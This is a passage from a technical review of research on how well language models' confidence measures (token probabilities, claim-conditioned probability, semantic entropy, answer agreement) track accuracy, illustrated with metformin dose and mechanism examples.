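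Ma and colleagues also corrected the scores using answers marked right or wrong, and as few as 50 helped a lot. The correction didn't always work on other questions. For the same Llama model, a correction fitted on the harder problems increased the error on the easier ones by about 0.2. Correcting a model's confidence in doses therefore requires a set of its dose answers marked right or wrong, preferably to questions as difficult as those it will be asked.

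Studies disagree about whether all reasoning models behave like this. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss, from OpenAI, and Magistral, from Mistral, settled on one option early and then gave it nearly all the probability. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options, and their final probabilities stayed spread out and were about as well calibrated as those of base models, or better. But Yaldiz and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both found that Qwen3's probabilities were close to 1. The three teams used different questions and prompts, which may explain the disagreement. A model that is well calibrated on one test may therefore not be well calibrated on questions about doses.

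*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares three measures of confidence in models that answer questions about images, using 16 combinations of model and dataset. The answer's probability had the lowest calibration error in 13 combinations without reasoning, but agreement between repeated answers did best in 13 with reasoning.

OpenAI requires developers who want token probabilities to switch reasoning off, which avoids the copying problem. But the probabilities are then for the answer the model gives without reasoning, and it might give a different dose with reasoning.

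### Numbers stated in the prompt

Token probabilities can also respond to features of a question that are irrelevant to the right answer. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) showed this with simple problems about chance in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*. A typical prompt describes a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and stops just before the colour of the marble drawn. The model should give red a probability of about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

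All twelve models they tested did badly. On the marble problems, a rule that always gives 70% to the more common colour came closer to the right probabilities than any of the models. Lovering and colleagues traced the errors to several causes:

- Word order mattered. GPT-4o mini often chose the colour that came first in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B the one that came second, whatever the numbers were.
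- The words themselves mattered. When the prompt listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 versions of the problem. When white came first, it tended to choose the more common colour instead.
- The frequency of the numbers in ordinary text mattered. In base models, the calibration error tended to be larger when one number was much more common than the other. In several post-trained models, including GPT-4o, it tended to be smaller.

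Post-training led models to give more of their probability to the valid options and less to other words, but it also concentrated that probability too heavily on one option.

In the marble task, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and the right output is a set of probabilities, such as 49.8% for blue and 50.2% for red. A model that always answers "red" gets the probabilities wrong, but it hasn't got a fact wrong. When someone asks for a dose, the model has to recall a number, and it is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often such numbers are right. A model could therefore fail the marble task and still be well calibrated on doses.

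The effects of order and wording are the most likely to carry over, at least when the user supplies the options. "Is the starting dose 500 mg or 850 mg?" might produce different probabilities from "Is it 850 mg or 500 mg?", so a careful test would ask both. The tendency to put too much probability on one option may also carry over, since Müller and colleagues found it in post-trained models on factual questions.

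Lovering and colleagues' result on frequency doesn't show that models prefer common numbers when they recall a dose, because it measured how common the numbers in the prompt were, and the answer to the marble problems was a colour. A model might still favour 500 mg for an obscure drug because 500 appears so often in text about other drugs. To find out, researchers would need to test drugs whose correct doses are unusual numbers and check whether the model answers with more common numbers instead and gives them high probabilities.

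## Token probabilities inside an explanation

A dose is only a few tokens long, and most of the model's uncertainty is in the probabilities of the number's tokens. An explanation can run to hundreds of tokens, and many of them, such as "the" and "which", state no facts. Any uncertainty about the mechanism may appear in the probabilities of only one or two words.

### One number for a whole explanation

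Suppose a model explains how metformin works in 40 tokens and gives each of them a probability of 0.9. The product is 0.015 and the geometric mean is 0.9, but neither is the chance that the explanation is true. The product is tiny because the same explanation could be worded in many other ways, and each wording gets a small share of the probability. The geometric mean corrects for length, but it can stay high even when an important token has a low probability.

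Suppose instead that 39 of the 40 tokens have a probability of 0.98. The other token, "inhibits" in "metformin inhibits complex I", has only 0.35 because the model might have written "activates" instead. The geometric mean is 0.955, which is higher than for the explanation with 0.9 throughout. It would have been 0.98 if the model had been as sure of "inhibits" as of the other tokens, so a doubt that could reverse the explanation lowers the mean by only 0.025. In an explanation of 400 tokens, the same doubt would lower it by about 0.0025.

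The geometric mean can be useless for long answers in practice too. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) had models write biographies and compared each biography's geometric mean with the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other measures are also unreliable. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 of them on three older open models. Across four tasks, including short and long factual answers, the link between uncertainty and unsupported content varied widely and was often weak.

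Using the lowest token probability instead of the mean would flag the uncertainty about "inhibits", but it would also produce false alarms. A model that splits its probability between "lowers" and "reduces" might give 0.35 to the word it generates, even though either word would be correct.

Many researchers therefore score each claim separately. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) calls a single score for a long answer impractical because it can't show which claims are wrong. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) adds that a single token is too small to carry a meaning.

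### Three kinds of doubt

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three kinds of doubt that a token probability mixes together:

- Which point to make next. After "Metformin", a model could describe what the drug does to complex I or what it does to blood glucose.
- Which wording to use. The model could write "inhibits" or "blocks".
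- Which fact is true. The model could write "inhibits" or "activates".

Only doubt about the fact is a sign of a possible error. Fadeeva and colleagues designed a measure called claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to leave out the other two kinds.

To compute it for a word, their program takes the ten words that the model considered most likely at that point and puts each one in place of the chosen word. A second, much smaller model then judges whether the new text implies the original, contradicts it or does neither. Words that imply the original count as the same fact in other wording. Words that contradict it count as rival facts. The rest count as other points the model could have made, and the program ignores them. The formula is

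CCP(*x*) = Σₐ *p*(*a*) / (Σₐ *p*(*a*) + Σᵣ *p*(*r*))

where *x* is the chosen word, *a* stands for each word that agrees with it (including *x* itself), *r* stands for each rival, and *p* is the probability of a word given the text so far.

Here are two made-up cases in which a model writes "inhibits" after "Metformin" with the same probability:

| Possible next word | How it relates to "inhibits" | Doubt about wording | Doubt about the fact |
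|---|---|---|---|
| inhibits | The chosen word | 35% | 35% |
| blocks | Agrees | 40% | 5% |
| activates | Contradicts | 5% | 40% |
| lowers | Begins another point | 20% | 20% |
| CCP | | 75/80 = 94% | 40/80 = 50% |

Fadeeva and colleagues score a whole claim by multiplying the CCPs of its words, counting function words such as "the" as 1. They tested this on biographies of famous people, with each model scoring the biographies it had written. An automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia judged whether the claims were true.

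| AUROC for claims | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean, so it ranks claims the same way. CCP did best for every model, though it was only a little better than chance for GPT-3.5. OpenAI gave access to only five alternative words for that model, which probably explains a small part of the shortfall. When two people checked 100 of Vicuna's claims by hand, CCP reached 0.78 and the product 0.67. In a larger hand-checked sample of 1,603 claims in Chinese by Yi 6B, CCP reached 0.64 and the product 0.52.

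In a biography of Madonna, for example, CCP helped by flagging an incorrect number of Grammy awards, while the product of token probabilities flagged a true claim. But Fadeeva and colleagues did not test calibration, so a CCP of 80% may not mean that a claim is 80% likely to be true.

CCP may also work less well on drugs than on biographies. A person has only one year of birth, so 1941 contradicts 1942. But a drug can inhibit two enzymes, so "metformin inhibits complex I" doesn't contradict the same sentence about another enzyme. The second model might treat the other enzyme as a separate point, and CCP would be close to 100% even if the language model gave several enzymes similar probabilities. For doses, CCP could instead be too low, because the second model might classify 850 mg as contradicting 500 mg even though both are right.

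### Comparing the same claim under two descriptions

Another way to remove doubt about wording is to measure the probability of the same claim twice. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measure it once after a prompt that describes factual statements and once after a prompt that describes non-factual ones. If true and false claims are equally common, the confidence is

*q*₁ / (*q*₁ + *q*₀)

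where *q*₁ is the claim's length-normalised probability after the factual prompt and *q*₀ is the same after the non-factual one. If *q*₁ were 0.30 and *q*₀ were 0.20, the confidence would be 60%. An unusual drug name would lower both values, so most of its effect should cancel out.

On a set of true and false statements in English, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.55, perplexity 0.72 and the contrast 0.78. Adjusting for length, as perplexity does, therefore gave much of the gain over sequence probability without any contrast.

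The contrast was better calibrated than sequence probability on average over eight languages, but worse in English, with a calibration error of 0.16 against 0.12. Its Brier score in English was 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 from giving every statement a confidence of 50%, so the contrast is of little use as a probability, even though it ranks statements fairly well. Srey and colleagues used single statements, whereas a claim in the middle of an explanation also depends on the text before it.

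### False words in 157 biographies

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduced HalluEntity, the most detailed dataset on which words in a long answer are false. It contains 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues had collected and checked claim by claim. GPT-4o divided the text into 18,785 units, such as "March 9, 1941" or "was born", and used the checked claims to label each unit true or false. Yeh and colleagues then corrected the labels by hand.

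About 15% of the units were false. False units tend to be longer than true ones, so the shares are higher when we count words:

| Kind of word | Share in false units |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 36.2% |
| Common nouns | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 28.9% |
| All words outside named entities | 18.2% |
| Names of people | 13.4% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 11.7% |

For many types of named entity, such as names, dates and amounts, the share in false units exceeded 30%. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT makes more mistakes about specific facts than about everything else, because the words outside named entities include "he", "is" and "on", which the labelling rules count as true unless they belong to a longer false unit. Among words that carry content, the differences were small. Common nouns were in false units slightly more often than proper nouns, and nearly as often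 as numbers.

A word's position in its sentence made a larger difference. Of the first six words, 9% were in false units, compared with 25% of those in the middle and 36% of the last six. Part of this pattern comes from the labelling rules too, since sentences often open with words such as "He was" and end with a place or a date.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether five scores could find the false units. Likelihood is the token probability itself, and entropy measures how widely the model's probability spreads over all possible next tokens. SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence. Focus scores only keywords, such as names, nouns and numbers. It also adjusts for how rare a word is and carries doubt forward from earlier words to the ones that depend on them. These are the results with Llama 3 8B, at the threshold that best balances the last two columns:

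| Score | AUROC | Share of flagged units that were false | Share of false units flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Flagging units at random would give 15% in the middle column, so likelihood was hardly better than chance. The best threshold for CCP flagged every unit. Results were similar across 17 models, and larger models were rarely much better than smaller ones from the same family.

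Even Focus's lead comes partly from the labels, because Focus ignores function words and most of those are labeled true by default. Suppose 60% of the true units were function words and every false unit was a content word. Flagging every content word would then give an AUROC of 0.80 without any information about which facts were true.

Likelihood failed in two main ways. It flagged many true names as doubtful, because a name is hard to predict whether or not it is right. It also flagged too many true words near the start of sentences and missed too many false ones near the end. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, it marked the opening words "Fernandinho began" as more doubtful than "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" later in the sentence. The model's confidence rose through the sentence even as the share of false words rose.

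The largest weakness of this test is that other models scored ChatGPT's text. A low probability from Llama 3 shows that Llama would have written something else, not that ChatGPT was unsure. Fadeeva and colleagues had criticised earlier work for the same reason. When they used each model to score the biographies it had generated, CCP did better than 0.57 in all four cases, but those scores were for whole claims rather than individual units.

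Results on biographies may also not carry over to explanations, because a wrong birthplace has little effect on the rest of the text.

### When models score their own answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, avoided the problem of using one model to score another. They had two Llama models answer short trivia questions (TriviaQA), requests for long factual texts (LongFact) and medical questions that call for long answers (HealthBench). They scored each name, date, citation or similar detail in the answers by its least probable token.

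| AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, short trivia answers | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Perplexity, long factual texts | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity, long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Linear probe, long medical answers | 0.86 | 0.87 |

This is the best evidence that token probability separates true from false content less well in long answers than in short ones, since only the questions and the length of the answers changed, not the models or the score. The details in the long answers were still mostly specific facts, so this doesn't compare facts with explanations.

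Labels for the long answers were also less reliable. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the details using web searches. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly rejected 16% of the unchanged details. Labelling mistakes like these lower the AUROC of any score.

They can't explain all of the drop, though, because the linear probe did much better on the same labels. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities. Obeso and colleagues trained it on labelled answers to other questions, so some of its advantage may come from learning the labeller's habits. But the result suggests that a model's internal activity contains information missing from its token probabilities about whether a detail is true.

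### After an early mistake

Confidence late in an answer is hard to interpret because each token's probability depends on everything before it. If a model wrongly writes that metformin activates complex I, it may then write that the cell has more energy. The second claim follows from the first, so every later token could have a high probability. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that each token can be likely given the ones before it while the claim as a whole is false.

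*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured how errors spread through long answers. It tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as multiplying matrices and predicting a program's output. Each task has one right answer with many parts, so a computer can mark every part without error. When 15% of the earlier parts were wrong, the next ones were right about half the time.

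Amit and colleagues tested whether the early errors caused the later ones, using a task in which models replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. They changed some of the letters a model had already written and had it continue. Adding errors made the next letter less likely to be right, even though the right letter doesn't depend on the earlier ones. Correcting errors helped, but by less. Explanations may be more vulnerable to this because their later steps do depend on the earlier ones.

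The models' confidence was also a poor guide to which parts of an answer were wrong. For many models, the AUROC within a single answer was between 0.45 and 0.7. Pooling parts from many answers can give a higher AUROC, but someone reading one explanation of metformin needs to know which of its claims to check. Reasoning made the models more accurate, but it made their confidence worse at ranking right parts above wrong ones.

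These tasks involve calculation or following a rule rather than recalling facts about the world. They show that confidence can fail to track accuracy inside a long answer, even when the grading is perfect, but they don't show how often this happens in explanations.

### Calibrating each claim

Several teams now try to give every claim in an answer its own calibrated confidence. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split answers into claims of up to 15 words. For open models, they combine the geometric mean of a claim's token probabilities with how often the claim appears in repeated answers. For GPT-4o, they replace the token probabilities with the model's self-reported confidence.

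The lowest calibration error was 0.006, for GPT-4o on trivia questions. The confidence score in that case came entirely from agreement between repeated answers, so the result is not evidence about token probability. The score was also worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones than the geometric mean of token probabilities over the whole answer, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.77. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4o's calibration error rose to 0.412 because it stated false claims with high confidence.

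The open models are a better test of token probability, and their results were mixed. These are the calibration errors on trivia questions:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the whole answer | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.310 |
| Combined score for each claim | 0.200 | 0.123 | 0.126 |

Scoring claims separately made calibration worse for two of the three models. However, trivia answers are short, so splitting them into claims offers little benefit.

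Bouchard and colleagues tested longer texts. Their best scores, which also rely on repeated answers, had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80 for claims in biographies, but only 0.67 to 0.72 for claims about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Few of the claim scores had a calibration error below 0.1, but the scores can still help to filter an answer. Removing the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims with the lowest confidence raised the share that was true from 72% to about 90%.

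*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to train a model to give its confidence in each claim as it reasons. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses claim scores, including CCP, to decide which claims to keep, and aims to guarantee a chosen level of accuracy for each prompt. Müller and colleagues included CCP in a comparison of four methods on long scientific answers.

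### Claims about causes

None of these studies reports how well token probability works for causal claims as opposed to names and numbers. Bouchard and colleagues found little variation between their four science and geography topics. But a text about a nerve can both give the nerve's length and explain what the nerve does, so results by topic can't show whether one kind of claim is harder to score. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction* has the same limitation because its data are sorted into topics such as cities, inventions and events.

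A literature search up to early December 2026 found no study that makes this comparison inside explanations. The closest is *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), which measures entropy and calibration for several types of causal relation. It uses multiple-choice questions, so the models choose a relation from a list instead of writing an explanation.

Errors in causal claims are probably harder to detect. Obeso and colleagues point out that many factual errors are relational, meaning that everything the sentence names is real but the relationship it states is wrong. For example, Sebo and colleagues dispute the sentence "metformin lowers blood glucose by inhibiting complex I in the liver", but only how it connects the drug, the enzyme and the organ. All three exist, so a method that detects invented names would not flag the sentence.

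The scores that did best on biographies also ignore many of the words that express causes. CCP counts every word on a standard list of function words as certain, and that list includes "by", "because" and "not". If a model gave similar probabilities to "by inhibiting complex I" and "while inhibiting complex I", CCP would not reflect that uncertainty, although only "by" makes the claim causal. Focus also skips such words, and Yeh and colleagues found that it missed more of the false verbs than plain likelihood did. The verb may be the most important word in an explanation of how a drug works, as when the choice is between "inhibits" and "activates".

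## Confidence in a meaning, measured over repeated answers

CCP starts from the probabilities of one wording and is meant to remove the wording's effect. Semantic confidence measures confidence in a meaning more directly, by counting how often a model's repeated answers mean the same thing.

### Counting doses

Suppose someone asks a model for metformin's starting dose ten times and gets these made-up answers:

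| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| 500 mg twice a day | 3 |
| 500 mg twice daily, with meals | 2 |
| One 500 mg tablet morning and evening | 1 |
| 850 mg once a day | 3 |
| 1,000 mg once a day | 1 |

The first three rows describe the same dose, so the answers form three groups, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Semantic confidence is the share of the largest group, here 60%. That figure applies only to the most common answer, so a user shown "850 mg once a day" should use 30%, the share of that answer's group.

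Semantic entropy takes all the groups into account:

*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. It is 0 if all the answers agree, and it rises as they spread over more groups. In the example it is 0.90. If the other four answers had all been 850 mg, it would be 0.67, and if each had been a different dose, it would be 1.23. Semantic confidence is 60% in all three cases, so only entropy distinguishes a model that switches between two doses from one that names many.

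Researchers have to convert entropy to a scale from 0 to 1 before they can test its calibration, because entropy isn't a probability. One way is to divide it by its highest possible value and subtract the result from 1. With four possible doses, the highest value is ln 4, or 1.39, and the ten answers get a score of 35%. Calibration results for semantic entropy depend partly on which conversion researchers use.

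Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If a model would name its top dose 60% of the time in the long run, the share among ten answers will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and among fifty by about 7. The share also depends on the temperature. If the three doses differed in only one token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 would raise the top dose's share from 60% to about 73%.

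Low agreement can also mean that a question has several right answers. The label allows both 500 mg twice a day and 850 mg once a day, so nine of the ten answers are right even though semantic confidence is only 60%. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) reports a test on ambiguous questions, where an answer counted as correct if it fitted any reading of the question. The probability of the answer's text became a worse measure of uncertainty on these questions, while using repeated answers appeared to improve calibration considerably.

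*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of questions about specific facts that Haas and colleagues later revised. In one test, models answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 1. The more often the most common answer appeared, the more likely it was to be right, and this held for every model. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the frequency of that answer roughly equaled its accuracy.

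### Grouping explanations

A program can group doses by converting each one to milligrams and times per day. Explanations are harder to group because they can agree in part. Here are ten made-up explanations of how metformin lowers blood glucose:

| What the explanation states | Times given |
|---|---|
| The liver makes less glucose because metformin inhibits complex I | 4 |
| The same, and the gut also takes up more glucose | 2 |
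| The liver makes less glucose because metformin activates AMPK | 2 |
| The liver makes less glucose | 1 |
| The gut takes up more glucose | 1 |

A strict rule, two-way entailment, groups two answers only if each implies the other. The explanation that also mentions the gut implies the one in the first row, but the reverse isn't true, so they stay in separate groups. The largest group then has four answers, and semantic confidence is 40%. Grouping only by which enzyme the drug acts on gives 60% for complex I, and grouping only by whether the liver makes less glucose gives 90%.

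Each of these numbers is reasonable for a different claim. The 90% applies to the statement about the liver and would be misleading for an explanation that also names an enzyme. A calibration test has to grade answers by the same rule it uses to group them, or it will compare confidence in one claim with the accuracy of another.

Some researchers, including Bouchard and colleagues, check each claim against the repeated answers instead of grouping whole answers. A simple version scores a claim by the share of answers that contain it, but an explanation can leave out a true claim. Only two of the ten answers mention AMPK, so that claim scores 20%, although none of the other eight contradicts it. In the account that Ahmad and Akhtar accept, blocking complex I activates AMPK, so both claims are true. Questions about a dose don't have this problem, because every answer has to name one.

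Checking claims also takes a lot of computation. Müller and colleagues left claim-level semantic entropy out of their tests partly because, in trials, a language model often split an answer into tens or hundreds of trivial or irrelevant claims, each of which needed a separate check.

### Why next-token training might calibrate meanings

Base models learn to predict tokens, and nothing in that training mentions meanings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple argue that calibrated meanings can nevertheless emerge from it. Their argument has three steps:

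1. A miscalibrated model could lower its training loss. Suppose that when a model's semantic confidence is 70%, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. The usual training loss is lowest when confidence matches accuracy, so the model could reduce it by making every wording of its top answer less likely until its confidence fell to 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.
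2. Training doesn't leave easy improvements unused. If an adjustment lowers the loss and the model could easily learn it, a base model will already have done so. This is an assumption, though earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of it.
3. The adjustment is easy if the model can predict its own answers. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "500 mg twice a day" less likely it has to change its probabilities from the first token on. For that it needs an estimate of how often it would end up giving that answer, but it doesn't need to know whether the answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates needs only a small extra calculation to make the adjustment. They don't prove that training will find it.

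A base model should therefore be semantically calibrated on questions that resemble its training data, provided it can predict, before it starts writing, how often its answers will have each meaning.

This leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated, whether they reply with a word or a full sentence. Post-training with rewards or human preferences may break the calibration, because step 1 applies only to the usual training loss. Chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, may also break it, because a model often can't predict its conclusion before it has worked through the reasoning.

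Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1. If the wording of the answers could vary, another language model grouped them by meaning.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because their confidence was too high.

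Chain-of-thought made base models underconfident on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. For example, if seven out of ten attempts reach the right number and the other three give different wrong answers, semantic confidence is 70% even though the top answer is right.

The team also tested step 3 more directly by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would be distributed. Across 15 combinations of model size and answer style on GSM8K, models whose answers were easier to predict tended to be better calibrated. The chain-of-thought answers were among the hardest to predict.

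All of these questions have short answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about explanations. The theory applies to any rule for sorting answers, such as whether an explanation mentions complex I. A base model can probably predict how often it will give 500 mg as the dose, or the liver as the organ. A detail in the tenth sentence of an explanation depends on the nine sentences before it, so the model may be less able to predict it. If the theory is right, semantic confidence could be well calibrated for doses and for the main claims of an explanation, but less so for its details.

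The evidence on post-training is also less settled than these results suggest. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024) compares Llama 3.1 70B before and after instruction tuning, using a language model to rate how consistent Llama's answers are with one another. After tuning, token-level scores were consistently worse for deciding which answers to keep, but scores based on meaning were about as good as before or better. This suggests that earlier work may have overestimated the harm to calibration, though the comparison covers only one model, while Nakkiran and colleagues tested many.

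### Long answers that end in a verdict

Müller and colleagues tested agreement between repeated answers on 685,000 long responses to science and maths questions from seven datasets. The responses came from 12 open models, all post-trained and some of them reasoning models.

Each model answered each prompt ten times. For multiple-choice questions, it saw one option at a time, reasoned about it and judged it correct or incorrect. A response's confidence was the share of the ten that reached the same verdict or, for calculations, the same number. Müller and colleagues compared this agreement score with three others:

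- Agreement between answers was the most reliable. Accuracy rose with agreement on both kinds of question, and answers varied more on the harder datasets.
- Self-reported confidence had no meaningful relationship with accuracy in models without reasoning. It did somewhat better in reasoning models, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss.
- The probability of "true", the measure that Kadavath and colleagues introduced, was close to 100% for several models whether or not the answer was right.
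- CCP was close to zero for long responses, because it multiplied a score for every token.

The result for CCP doesn't show that it fails on single claims, which is what Fadeeva and colleagues designed it for.

The responses averaged 838 tokens on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the agreement score depended only on the conclusion. A model could give ten conflicting accounts of how metformin works, end each with the verdict that the option is correct, and get a confidence of 100%. About 87% of the responses ended in a verdict like this and the rest in a number. The study is therefore evidence about short answers reached through reasoning, and does not show whether the reasoning is true.

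Yes-or-no verdicts can also make agreement look more informative than it is. Suppose the majority verdict is right 75% of the time, however large the majority. Responses in the majority will be right 75% of the time and those in the minority 25%, so accuracy will seem to rise with agreement. But a user who always took the majority verdict would learn nothing from the size of the majority. This effect probably explains only part of Müller and colleagues' result, because they found that confidence was well aligned with accuracy, which it wouldn't be if accuracy took only two values.

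### Clinical questions

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared measures of confidence on 1,810 medical questions from eleven specialties. Ten open models wrote out an answer to each question and picked one of four options. To calculate semantic entropy, Testoni and Calixto sampled ten responses, changed the order of the options each time, and grouped the responses by the option chosen.

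Semantic entropy did best overall. Self-reported confidence tended to be more reliable in larger models, while semantic entropy worked well in nearly all of them, including the smallest. For two reasoning models, Testoni and Calixto give exact results on the six more common specialties:

| | DeepSeek-R1 70B, AUROC | DeepSeek-R1 70B, calibration error | s1.1 32B, AUROC | s1.1 32B, calibration error |
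|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.66 | 0.168 | 0.74 | 0.159 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69 | 0.097 | 0.77 | 0.128 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.79 | 0.014 | 0.77 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.051 | 0.86 | 0.065 |

The third row comes from a formula that uses the length of the model's reasoning, the number of self-directed questions in it and how often "Wait" appears. This method has the lowest calibration error in the table, but it is also the only one that Testoni and Calixto fitted to answers marked right or wrong. It needs one response per question, while semantic entropy needs ten.

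The comparison is somewhat unfair to token probability, because the first two rows score the whole written answer, including its wording, while semantic entropy depends only on which option is chosen. Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of the answer's letter alone and got an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o on other medical questions, about as good as semantic entropy's result here.

Good discrimination didn't guarantee good calibration. When Testoni and Calixto repeated the test at a temperature of 1, DeepSeek-R1 had both the highest AUROC for semantic entropy (0.90) and the largest calibration error (0.119) of the ten models. Llama 3.2 3B got only 42% of the questions right, yet its AUROC was 0.87.

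Testoni and Calixto also sorted the questions by type. All ten models were 5 to 22 points more accurate on questions that ask for an explanation of a medical concept than on questions about treatment. Confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the harder types. This fits the idea that explanations are easier for models than doses, but the models chose their answers from a list, and treatment questions cover much more than doses.

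An earlier study, which Testoni and Calixto cite, used open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models answered each question 15 times, and doctors marked the answers. Agreement among a model's answers generally separated right from wrong better than token probability or self-reported confidence did. When GPT-4 counted how many answers matched the most common one, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.74, lower than most of the results with multiple-choice options. The models are older and the questions are different, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from having to group free-text answers.

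The same study shows that the grouping method matters. The researchers also turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were. This gave a higher AUROC than counting matches, from 0.68 to 0.79, but nearly all the scores fell between 0.8 and 1, so they were badly calibrated. Nearly every measure worked better on diagnosis than on treatment. For GPT-4, the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.79 on diagnosis and 0.71 on treatment.

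### The same falsehood every time

The main objection to all of these measures is that a model can repeat the same false answer every time. Its answers all come from the same training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who may have checked the fact independently. If a model has memorised a disputed account of how metformin works, it may give that account in all ten answers, and semantic confidence will then be 100% whether or not the account is true.

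Testoni and Calixto's results suggest that such errors are fairly common. For each question, they used 20 repeated answers to build a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the sets held an average of only 1.08 options, and 14.5% of them lacked the right one. Sampling more answers probably wouldn't help with many of these questions, because the model rarely produced a serious alternative to its wrong answer.

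One reply is that calibration already accounts for repeated errors. If many of the answers a model gave every time were false, its accuracy at 100% confidence would be low and its calibration error would be high. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated even on SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. So on ordinary factual questions, these models don't seem to repeat falsehoods more often than their confidence implies.

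That reply doesn't cover misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, because its questions aren't typical of the training data. Their theory also depends on the content of the training text. If 90% of the text on metformin names complex I in the liver, a model that predicts text well should name it in about 90% of its answers, whether or not the text is right. This is less of a problem for the starting dose, because a label settles it and other documents copy the label.

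Adjusting the scores using answers marked right or wrong can fix calibration, but it can't separate unanimous right answers from unanimous wrong ones, because they all have the same score.

Kissling and colleagues found that averaging over paraphrases of the question can expose some of these errors, but a model may repeat a firmly memorised falsehood however the question is worded. Asking other models has a similar weakness if they were trained on the same documents.

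Some answers that a model repeats are marked false only because the answer key is wrong. Amit and colleagues warn that tests of uncertainty in long answers are highly sensitive to faulty labels. If researchers disagree about how a drug works, graders may not be able to tell a repeated error from a correct answer until the dispute is settled.

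## What a model says about its own confidence

Repeating a question ten times is slow, and token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. Asking a model how sure it is takes one more line in the prompt and works with any chatbot, but it is hard to know what the reply measures.

### Four forms of self-report

A model that has given metformin's starting dose as 500 mg twice a day can express its confidence in several ways:

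- A stated percentage, such as "85%".
- A hedge, such as "probably 500 mg twice a day".
- An abstention, where the model replaces the dose with "I don't know".
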